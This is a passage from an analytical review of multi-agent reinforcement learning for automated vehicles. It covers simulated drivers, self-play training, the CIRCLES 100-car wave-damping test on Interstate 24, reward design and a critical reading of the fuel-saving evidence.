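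The simulated human drivers are the weak point of these studies. Most use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in both training and testing, sometimes with several sets of parameters. Testing with a new mix of driving styles shows that the policy doesn't depend on one set of parameters, but every driver still follows the same formula. Wang, Li and colleagues checked that their simulated traffic matched the real turning counts, but this doesn't test how a person reacts when an AV stops in front of them for no visible reason. Simulators can also prevent crashes that would happen on a real road. In Wang, Li and colleagues' study, a built-in system brakes the AVs in an emergency whatever the policy decides.

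Few AVs interact at once, even in the larger studies. Liu, Cai and colleagues varied the AV share, but the number of AVs always stayed between 8 and 10. In *SIGN-MAPPO*'s main test, at most 12 AVs decide at the same time, because only the first car in each lane has a choice. The on-ramp study probably had about 20 AVs on the road at a time, judging by its traffic volume and travel times. Cars in Liu, Fan and colleagues' network completed about one trip a second, but each AV followed the learned policy only within 30 metres of an intersection and the IDM everywhere else. The study shows that one policy can be reused for the same small control problem in many places, but not that AVs can coordinate across a city.

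Success rates can also hide poor decisions. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making*, argue that a policy can complete every trip by being needlessly cautious. The time-to-collision rule in the *SIGN-MAPPO* comparison did this. It got every vehicle across, but the average crossing took 97 seconds. Han, Zhang and Meng propose comparing a policy's action probabilities with those from a long computer search for the best joint action. Their score is 1 when the two match and approaches 0 when the policy gives almost no probability to an action that the search favours.

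The score is also flawed because it penalizes the kind of convention that cars need when they cannot exchange messages. Suppose two AVs meet at the merge, and the search gives equal probability to either one going first. If each AV independently goes half the time, the score is 0.5, though both go at once in a quarter of cases. If the AV on the main road always goes first, the score is 0, though the two never collide. Han and colleagues' own training method also gets the best score. Comparing a policy with a search helps find where the policy goes wrong, but deciding which policy is better still requires measuring collisions and delays.

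### Training with many kinds of driver

During training, learned policies can control the other drivers in place of a formula. In self-play, an AV trains among copies of its own policy or earlier versions of it. As the policy improves, the other drivers improve too, and the situations get harder without anyone having to design them.

Training these policies takes an enormous amount of simulated driving. According to Rahmani and colleagues, Nocturne, a simulator built for this purpose, runs more than 2,000 steps a second. If each step covers a tenth of a second, that is more than three minutes of traffic. They report that newer simulators such as GPUDrive and PufferDrive are much faster. They also describe a large self-play project whose policies coped with kinds of drivers that were absent from training, although its reward needed extensive design.

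Self-play may still settle on strategies that are effective but not human-like, as Rahmani and colleagues note. For example, two copies of a policy might learn that the car with the longer gap behind it always yields. They would merge smoothly with each other but collide with a human driver who expects the car on the ramp to yield.

Human-regularised training addresses this by penalising a policy for departing from recorded human driving. In a common form of the penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

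(human probability) × exp(value/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people go in 20% of similar merges, and going is worth 2 points more than yielding. With λ = 0.25, the policy goes 99.9% of the time, almost as if the recordings didn't exist. With λ = 1 it goes 65% of the time, and with λ = 4, 29%.

A strong penalty is a poor choice for an AV that is supposed to damp waves, because human car-following makes the waves grow. The penalty makes more sense for the simulated human drivers around the AV. A designer could use it to train a varied population of human-like drivers, then train the AV among them without it. Rahmani and colleagues also recommend keeping the population diverse, because training can otherwise converge on a single driving style.

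The intersection and bottleneck studies did not train their AVs among simulated drivers modeled on recordings of human driving. Doing so would take more computation, because each simulated driver would need a neural network instead of a two-line formula. The recordings would also have to show how people respond to AVs that hold back or stop to manage traffic, and such recordings are scarce because so few AVs drive that way.

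## Central advice with local controllers on a real highway

The largest road test of wave-damping AVs combined central and distributed control. A server estimated the traffic for miles ahead and suggested speeds, and each car decided how to use them. The CIRCLES consortium, several of whose founders had worked on the Arizona ring experiment, ran the test in November 2022 with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system, and Jang and colleagues describe the learned controllers that nearly all the cars used.

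### Which level handles which coupling

The upper level is the speed planner, a program on the server. The lower level is a controller in each car. The system deals with the three sources of coupling in different places:

| Source of coupling | Where | How |
|---|---|---|
| Shared traffic state | Speed planner | Estimates speeds along the highway and suggests slowing before congestion |
| Rewards | Training of the car's controller | Penalises the fuel burned by the AV and by the cars behind it |
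| Constraints | Mostly the car's own cruise control | Keeps a safe gap to the car ahead |

The system has no mechanism for deciding which of two AVs may enter a gap in the next lane. None was needed, because a person steered each car and kept to an assigned lane.

Each AV reported its speed and position to the server once a second over the cellular network and received suggested speeds in return. The AVs did not message one another, so one AV's report could influence another only through the planner, which updated about once a minute. That is fast enough for responding to a stop-and-go wave, which takes more than six minutes to travel back a mile, but far too slow for coordinating two cars at a merge.

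### The speed planner

The planner's main source was INRIX, which sells live traffic data. INRIX gives one average speed across all lanes for each stretch of roughly half a mile, and updates it every minute. The data are about three minutes old when they arrive. Lee and colleagues cite research that found delays of three to five minutes, and occasionally ten.

In three minutes, a wave travelling at 15 km/h moves 750 metres, almost the length of one INRIX stretch. The raw data can therefore show that an area is congested, but not where the individual waves are. The planner tried to recover some of this detail in six steps:

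1. It combined each INRIX update with earlier ones to predict the present speeds.
2. It added the AVs' own reports from the last minute, which were current and specific to a lane, and gave them priority over INRIX.
3. It smoothed the result by averaging over the road ahead.
4. It looked for a standing bottleneck.
5. If it found one, it marked a stretch upstream where AVs should slow down, so that fewer cars arrived at once.
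6. It published a suggested speed for every point in every lane.

In step 3, the suggested speed at position x is the average of the estimated speeds between x and x + w, where w is the only number the designer has to choose. Suppose w is 1 km and traffic flows at 30 m/s until it meets a long queue moving at 10 m/s. An AV 600 metres before the queue gets a suggested speed of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 m/s. At 300 metres the suggested speed is 16 m/s, and at the queue it is 10 m/s. The AV slows down over a kilometre instead of braking at the last moment, and a gap opens in front of it.

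Giving priority to the AVs' reports could unintentionally lower the speed that the planner suggests to the next AV, because an AV that is opening a gap drives more slowly than the traffic around it.

### Cruise control by remote button press

The 100 cars came from three manufacturers, and Lee and colleagues report that 97 were Nissan Rogues. The researchers could not send acceleration commands to the Rogues, so they fitted each with a small computer and a custom circuit that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. The learned policy chose a maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds), and the car's adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusted its speed accordingly.

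The policy didn't use the distance or speed of the car ahead, so that it could work on as many car models as possible. Its inputs were the car's own speed and current settings, the planner's suggestions, and whether there was another car within about 80 metres ahead. Below 60 mph, it also received the planner's suggestions for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 km ahead. The car's ACC could still measure the gap, so safety didn't depend on the policy.

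Test drivers found some of the policy's settings uncomfortable, so the researchers limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. They also kept it between 20 and 73 mph at all times.

The Toyotas in the fleet accepted acceleration commands and used a hand-written controller. It calculated one acceleration for approaching the target speed, one for anticipating the leader's next move and one for staying safe, then applied the lowest of the three.

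### Training with one AV at a time

The learned controllers came from single-agent training in a one-lane simulation. The lead car replayed a drive that researchers had recorded on Interstate 24. One AV followed it, and behind the AV were 24 simulated IDM drivers, with settings that made waves grow. The team had used multi-agent training in a simulation of a Californian freeway, but the cars in Nashville all ran copies of a policy trained without any other AVs.

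This is less risky on a highway lane than at a merge. Effects travel backwards through traffic, so the AVs ahead of an AV mostly just make the vehicle it follows drive more smoothly. A single-lane model can't represent three slow AVs side by side, which would block drivers who wanted to overtake.

The policy went through five versions, and the early failures show how much depended on the reward.

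| Version | Main change | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the AV's own fuel use and acceleration | AVs crashed to avoid further penalties, or left huge gaps |
| 2 | Extra penalty when a safety rule had to step in | Still crashed; even when the AV saved fuel, traffic as a whole did not |
| 3 | Penalty for the fuel of the 24 followers too, and a longer horizon | No crashes; 20% more miles per gallon overall, but the AV kept the largest gap allowed |
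| 4 | Small penalty for long gaps; planner's suggestions added | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 (deployed) | Cruise-control settings instead of accelerations | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |

Much of Version 3's benefit to an AV's followers may come from its longer horizon rather than from including them in its objective. Alanqary and colleagues found that a single AV that minimised only its own acceleration helped its followers almost as much as one that took them into account.

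The deployed version's reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − u)² − c₃E − c₄P

where a is the AV's acceleration, v is its speed, u is the planner's suggestion and E is the average fuel consumption of the AV and its followers. P is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise. The weight c₂ connects the two levels. If it is too small, the car ignores the advice, and if it is too large, the car obeys advice that is three minutes old. Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*, a research note from the state's transportation department, describes a good local controller in similar terms, as one that balances obeying the planner against falling too far behind.

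*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on a version that controlled acceleration directly. The researchers used only four recorded drives, chosen because they contained waves, and cut them into 50-second pieces. The AV chose a new acceleration once a second, so each piece had only 50 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward at the end of a piece still counted for 95% of an immediate one, which largely avoids the problem of late rewards losing their weight. But with Jang and colleagues' IDM settings, a slow change takes about 30 seconds to reach the twenty-fourth follower, so only the AV's actions in the first 20 seconds of a 50-second piece can affect that driver's fuel use before the piece ends.

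### Savings in simulation

Jang and colleagues tested the deployed policy with 4% AVs and two versions of the planner, one of which included the slow stretch before bottlenecks. The table compares the results with traffic that had only IDM drivers. I calculated the changes from their figures.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | −17 to −23% | +2 to +3% | −2% |
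| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Free flow | 0% | +2% | 0% |

With the deployed policy, the same number of vehicles passed the bottleneck whichever planner the researchers used, so the slow stretch did not let more vehicles through. The deployed policy combined one policy for low speeds with another for speeds above 60 mph, because the low-speed policy did well in traffic waves but slowed free-flowing traffic by 28 to 34%.

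In another simulated drive through congestion, again with 4% AVs, miles per gallon rose by 9.1%. The 9% energy gain in the paper's conclusion comes from this simulation, although a reader could easily mistake it for the result of the road test.

#### Lane changes

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their acceleration version on six recorded drives not used for training, with 200 simulated cars behind each. They then added a lane-changing model, based on data from the same highway, that let cars cut in ahead of any vehicle or leave the lane. The table shows the increase in miles per gallon across all the cars.

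| Recorded drive | 4% AVs, no lane changes | 4% AVs, lane changes | 10% AVs, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free flow) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 18.6% |

Lane changes reduced the average gain with 4% AVs from 11.1% to 9.2%. The loss was much larger on drives 5 and 6, where smoothing could help most. This fits the concern that drivers cut into the gaps an AV needs. The paper's headline saving of "over 15%" is for drive 6, where throughput also fell by 5%.

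#### How much the central advice adds

Without the planner, the gain on drive 6 (4% AVs, no lane changes) fell only from 20.0% to 16.9%. Jang and colleagues compared two versions of another candidate controller over ten simulated scenarios. The version with live traffic data saved 16.6% of energy on average, and a copy trained to imitate it using only the car's own sensors saved 14.5%. In both cases, local sensing alone achieved about 85% of the benefit.

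The deployed policy may have depended on the advice more than these comparisons suggest, because both controllers in them could use the motion of the car ahead, while the Rogues' policy could not.

### Five mornings in November

The test ran from Monday 14 to Friday 18 November 2022. The team trained 170 drivers, who took turns looping around two overlapping routes of about seven miles each way. Two-thirds of the cars were assigned to lanes 2 or 3 and the rest to lane 4. The learned controller was meant to switch on only westbound, the direction with the morning congestion. The plan changed almost every day:

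| Day | Main fleet | Problems with the controller or server |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars on ordinary ACC | In a trial on 5 other cars, the planner's data did not get through |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather (8 cars tested the controller) | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | Planner offline for about 10 minutes; some eastbound locations mistaken for westbound |
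| Thursday | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | Planner slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 cars with the learned controller | None listed |

Friday was therefore the only day on which the full fleet ran with no listed fault. On Thursday, the query that gave cars their suggested speeds took more and more computation until the server couldn't keep up. For Friday, the team ran the query periodically and sent every car the stored answer, which made the query more than 100 times faster. Central advice scales well when it is delivered this way because many cars can share the same answer.

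Lee and colleagues also report that drivers had the controllers engaged only 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. They attribute the increase to drivers growing more comfortable and to more reliable traffic information. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the server trouble that Jang and colleagues recorded on Thursday.

#### The real penetration rate

The 4% penetration rate comes from the simulations. In the recorded data, about 1% of the points came from the test cars, but those data cover both directions, every lane and the hours from 6 to 10 a.m. The rate was higher where and when the AVs were driving.

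As a rough estimate, if 33 AVs shared one lane and each completed a loop every half hour, 66 would pass a given point per hour, or 3.7% of the traffic in a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour. If the controllers were engaged 78% of the time, active AVs would make up 2.9% of the traffic, or one for every 34 other vehicles. If they were engaged 38% of the time, the share would be 1.4%, or one for every 71.

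At the peak gain of 1.03 per driver calculated earlier for the IDM, 34 drivers enlarge a ripple by a factor of 2.7, and 71 drivers by a factor of about eight. Few controllers could offset that, and even Wu and colleagues' optimistic calculation required 6% AVs. The test did not remove all the waves, and Lee and colleagues had not expected it to.

### What the cameras recorded

The evidence comes from I-24 MOTION, a 4.2-mile section of the highway with 276 cameras on tall poles. Software extracts every vehicle's position and speed from the video. The system produced about 600,000 trajectories each morning, but bridges and the handover between computers break them up. The average piece lasts 18 seconds and covers 311 metres, which is too short to follow one driver through a whole wave.

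The team did not measure the surrounding traffic's fuel use but estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. Their fuel models are simplified versions of a detailed vehicle simulator and agree with it to within 4% on flat roads, but that comparison does not use measured fuel consumption. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) compares energy models with measurements from a chassis dynamometer, a treadmill for cars.

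#### The comparison behind the claim

Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest engaged AV, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. They had no AV-free road with the same traffic to use as a control, since the eastbound side didn't have the morning congestion. They also rejected comparing days, because traffic varies too much from one to the next. Vehicles close behind an AV had lower and steadier speeds, and lower estimated fuel consumption, than those further back.

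This is consistent with smoothing, but there are two other possible explanations. The first is that the estimate measures instantaneous consumption, or fuel per second, and slower cars usually burn less per second even if they burn more per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 0.8 grams a second at 10 m/s uses 80 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 0.9 grams a second at 12 m/s uses 75.

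The second is that distance from an AV partly reflects how dense the traffic is. If one car in 35 is an active AV, the AVs are about 580 metres apart in a jam with 60 cars per kilometre and 2.3 kilometres apart in light traffic with 15 per kilometre. Vehicles far behind any AV are more likely to be in fast, light traffic, so speed and fuel use per second would rise with distance even if the AVs had no effect.

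Another analysis partly addresses the second objection because it excludes fast traffic. Jang and colleagues plotted speed against acceleration for vehicles slower than 23 m/s between 7 and 8 a.m. on Friday. By their measure, the points for vehicles within 300 metres of an AV covered an area about 16% smaller than the points for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This is probably the best sign of smoothing in the data, though it comes from a small sample of a single hour.

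They also compare Friday with Monday and Tuesday, despite their own warning. Speeds varied less on Friday, but bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday, and three mornings are too few to separate the AVs' effect from ordinary variation.

#### Two episodes on the highway

Lee and colleagues looked for effects within a single day. On Wednesday at about 7 a.m., a wave shrank as two active AVs passed through it, grew as four inactive ones did, and shrank again when it met several active AVs. Following one wave avoids differences between days, but the researchers picked this wave afterwards, and conditions along the road also changed as it travelled.

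They also note that a large area of high fuel use on Wednesday, at about 8:25 a.m., coincided with a group of AVs whose controllers were off. Thursday had no such groups and no areas of high fuel use that large. The hill between kilometres 5 and 6 probably contributed, since Wednesday's area stretched from kilometre 5 to 6.5, though the same hill was there on Thursday. Rough traffic could also have led drivers to switch off their controllers, rather than the reverse.

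Lee and colleagues conclude only that the AVs "may still have had some positive contribution", and they report no percentage fuel saving. Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, was more confident in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). He said that such vehicles would not eliminate congestion but would significantly reduce fuel consumption for everyone on the road. The ring experiment and the simulations support that expectation. The road test shows that 100 cars can follow central advice with local controllers in real traffic, but not how much fuel they saved.

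A stronger test would switch the whole fleet's controllers on and off at random times over many mornings. Researchers could then compare traffic with and without the controllers on the same morning, and drivers would no longer choose when the controllers were active.

### Speed-limit signs on the same highway

In March 2024, another learned system began operating on Interstate 24, this one controlling speed limit signs instead of cars. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes 67 controllers along 17 miles of the highway, each setting the speed limit displayed at a fixed point.

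Signs reach every driver who passes them, whatever the share of AVs in traffic, but they work only if drivers obey. An AV affects only the drivers behind it, who have to slow down when it does unless they change lanes. It can also respond to a wave wherever it meets one, while the signs are fixed in place. The two could work together, because an AV that kept to the displayed limit would hold back drivers who might otherwise ignore the sign.

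The signs' controllers were trained with multi-agent methods, unlike the cars'. These methods suit the signs because neighbouring signs always act on the same stream of traffic, while in a sparse fleet the next AV may be a kilometre away. The signs are also permanent, so researchers can evaluate them with months of data instead of days. The 2025 paper uses I-24 MOTION trajectories to assess how well the signs warn drivers in advance. This assessment doesn't measure fuel savings, so its results can't replace the measurement missing from the 100-car test.

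### How much is there to save?

Smoothing stop-and-go waves can eliminate at most the extra emissions that the waves cause. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (March 2026) estimates this potential saving from I-24 MOTION recordings of weekday mornings, from 6 to 10 a.m., over the nine weeks between 17 May and 19 July 2024. The paper describes the recordings as the largest set of real trajectories showing stop-and-go waves on a freeway. It uses virtual vehicles, with their motion sampled once a second to suit an emission model.

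Nine weeks of data show day-to-day variation much better than the three mornings on which the learned controllers ran across the fleet. Unlike the road test, however, the estimate concerns what smoothing the waves could save, and a few AVs would achieve only part of that. The learned speed-limit signs were also already operating when the cameras recorded these waves, so if the signs had any smoothing effect, the estimate includes only the savings that remained.
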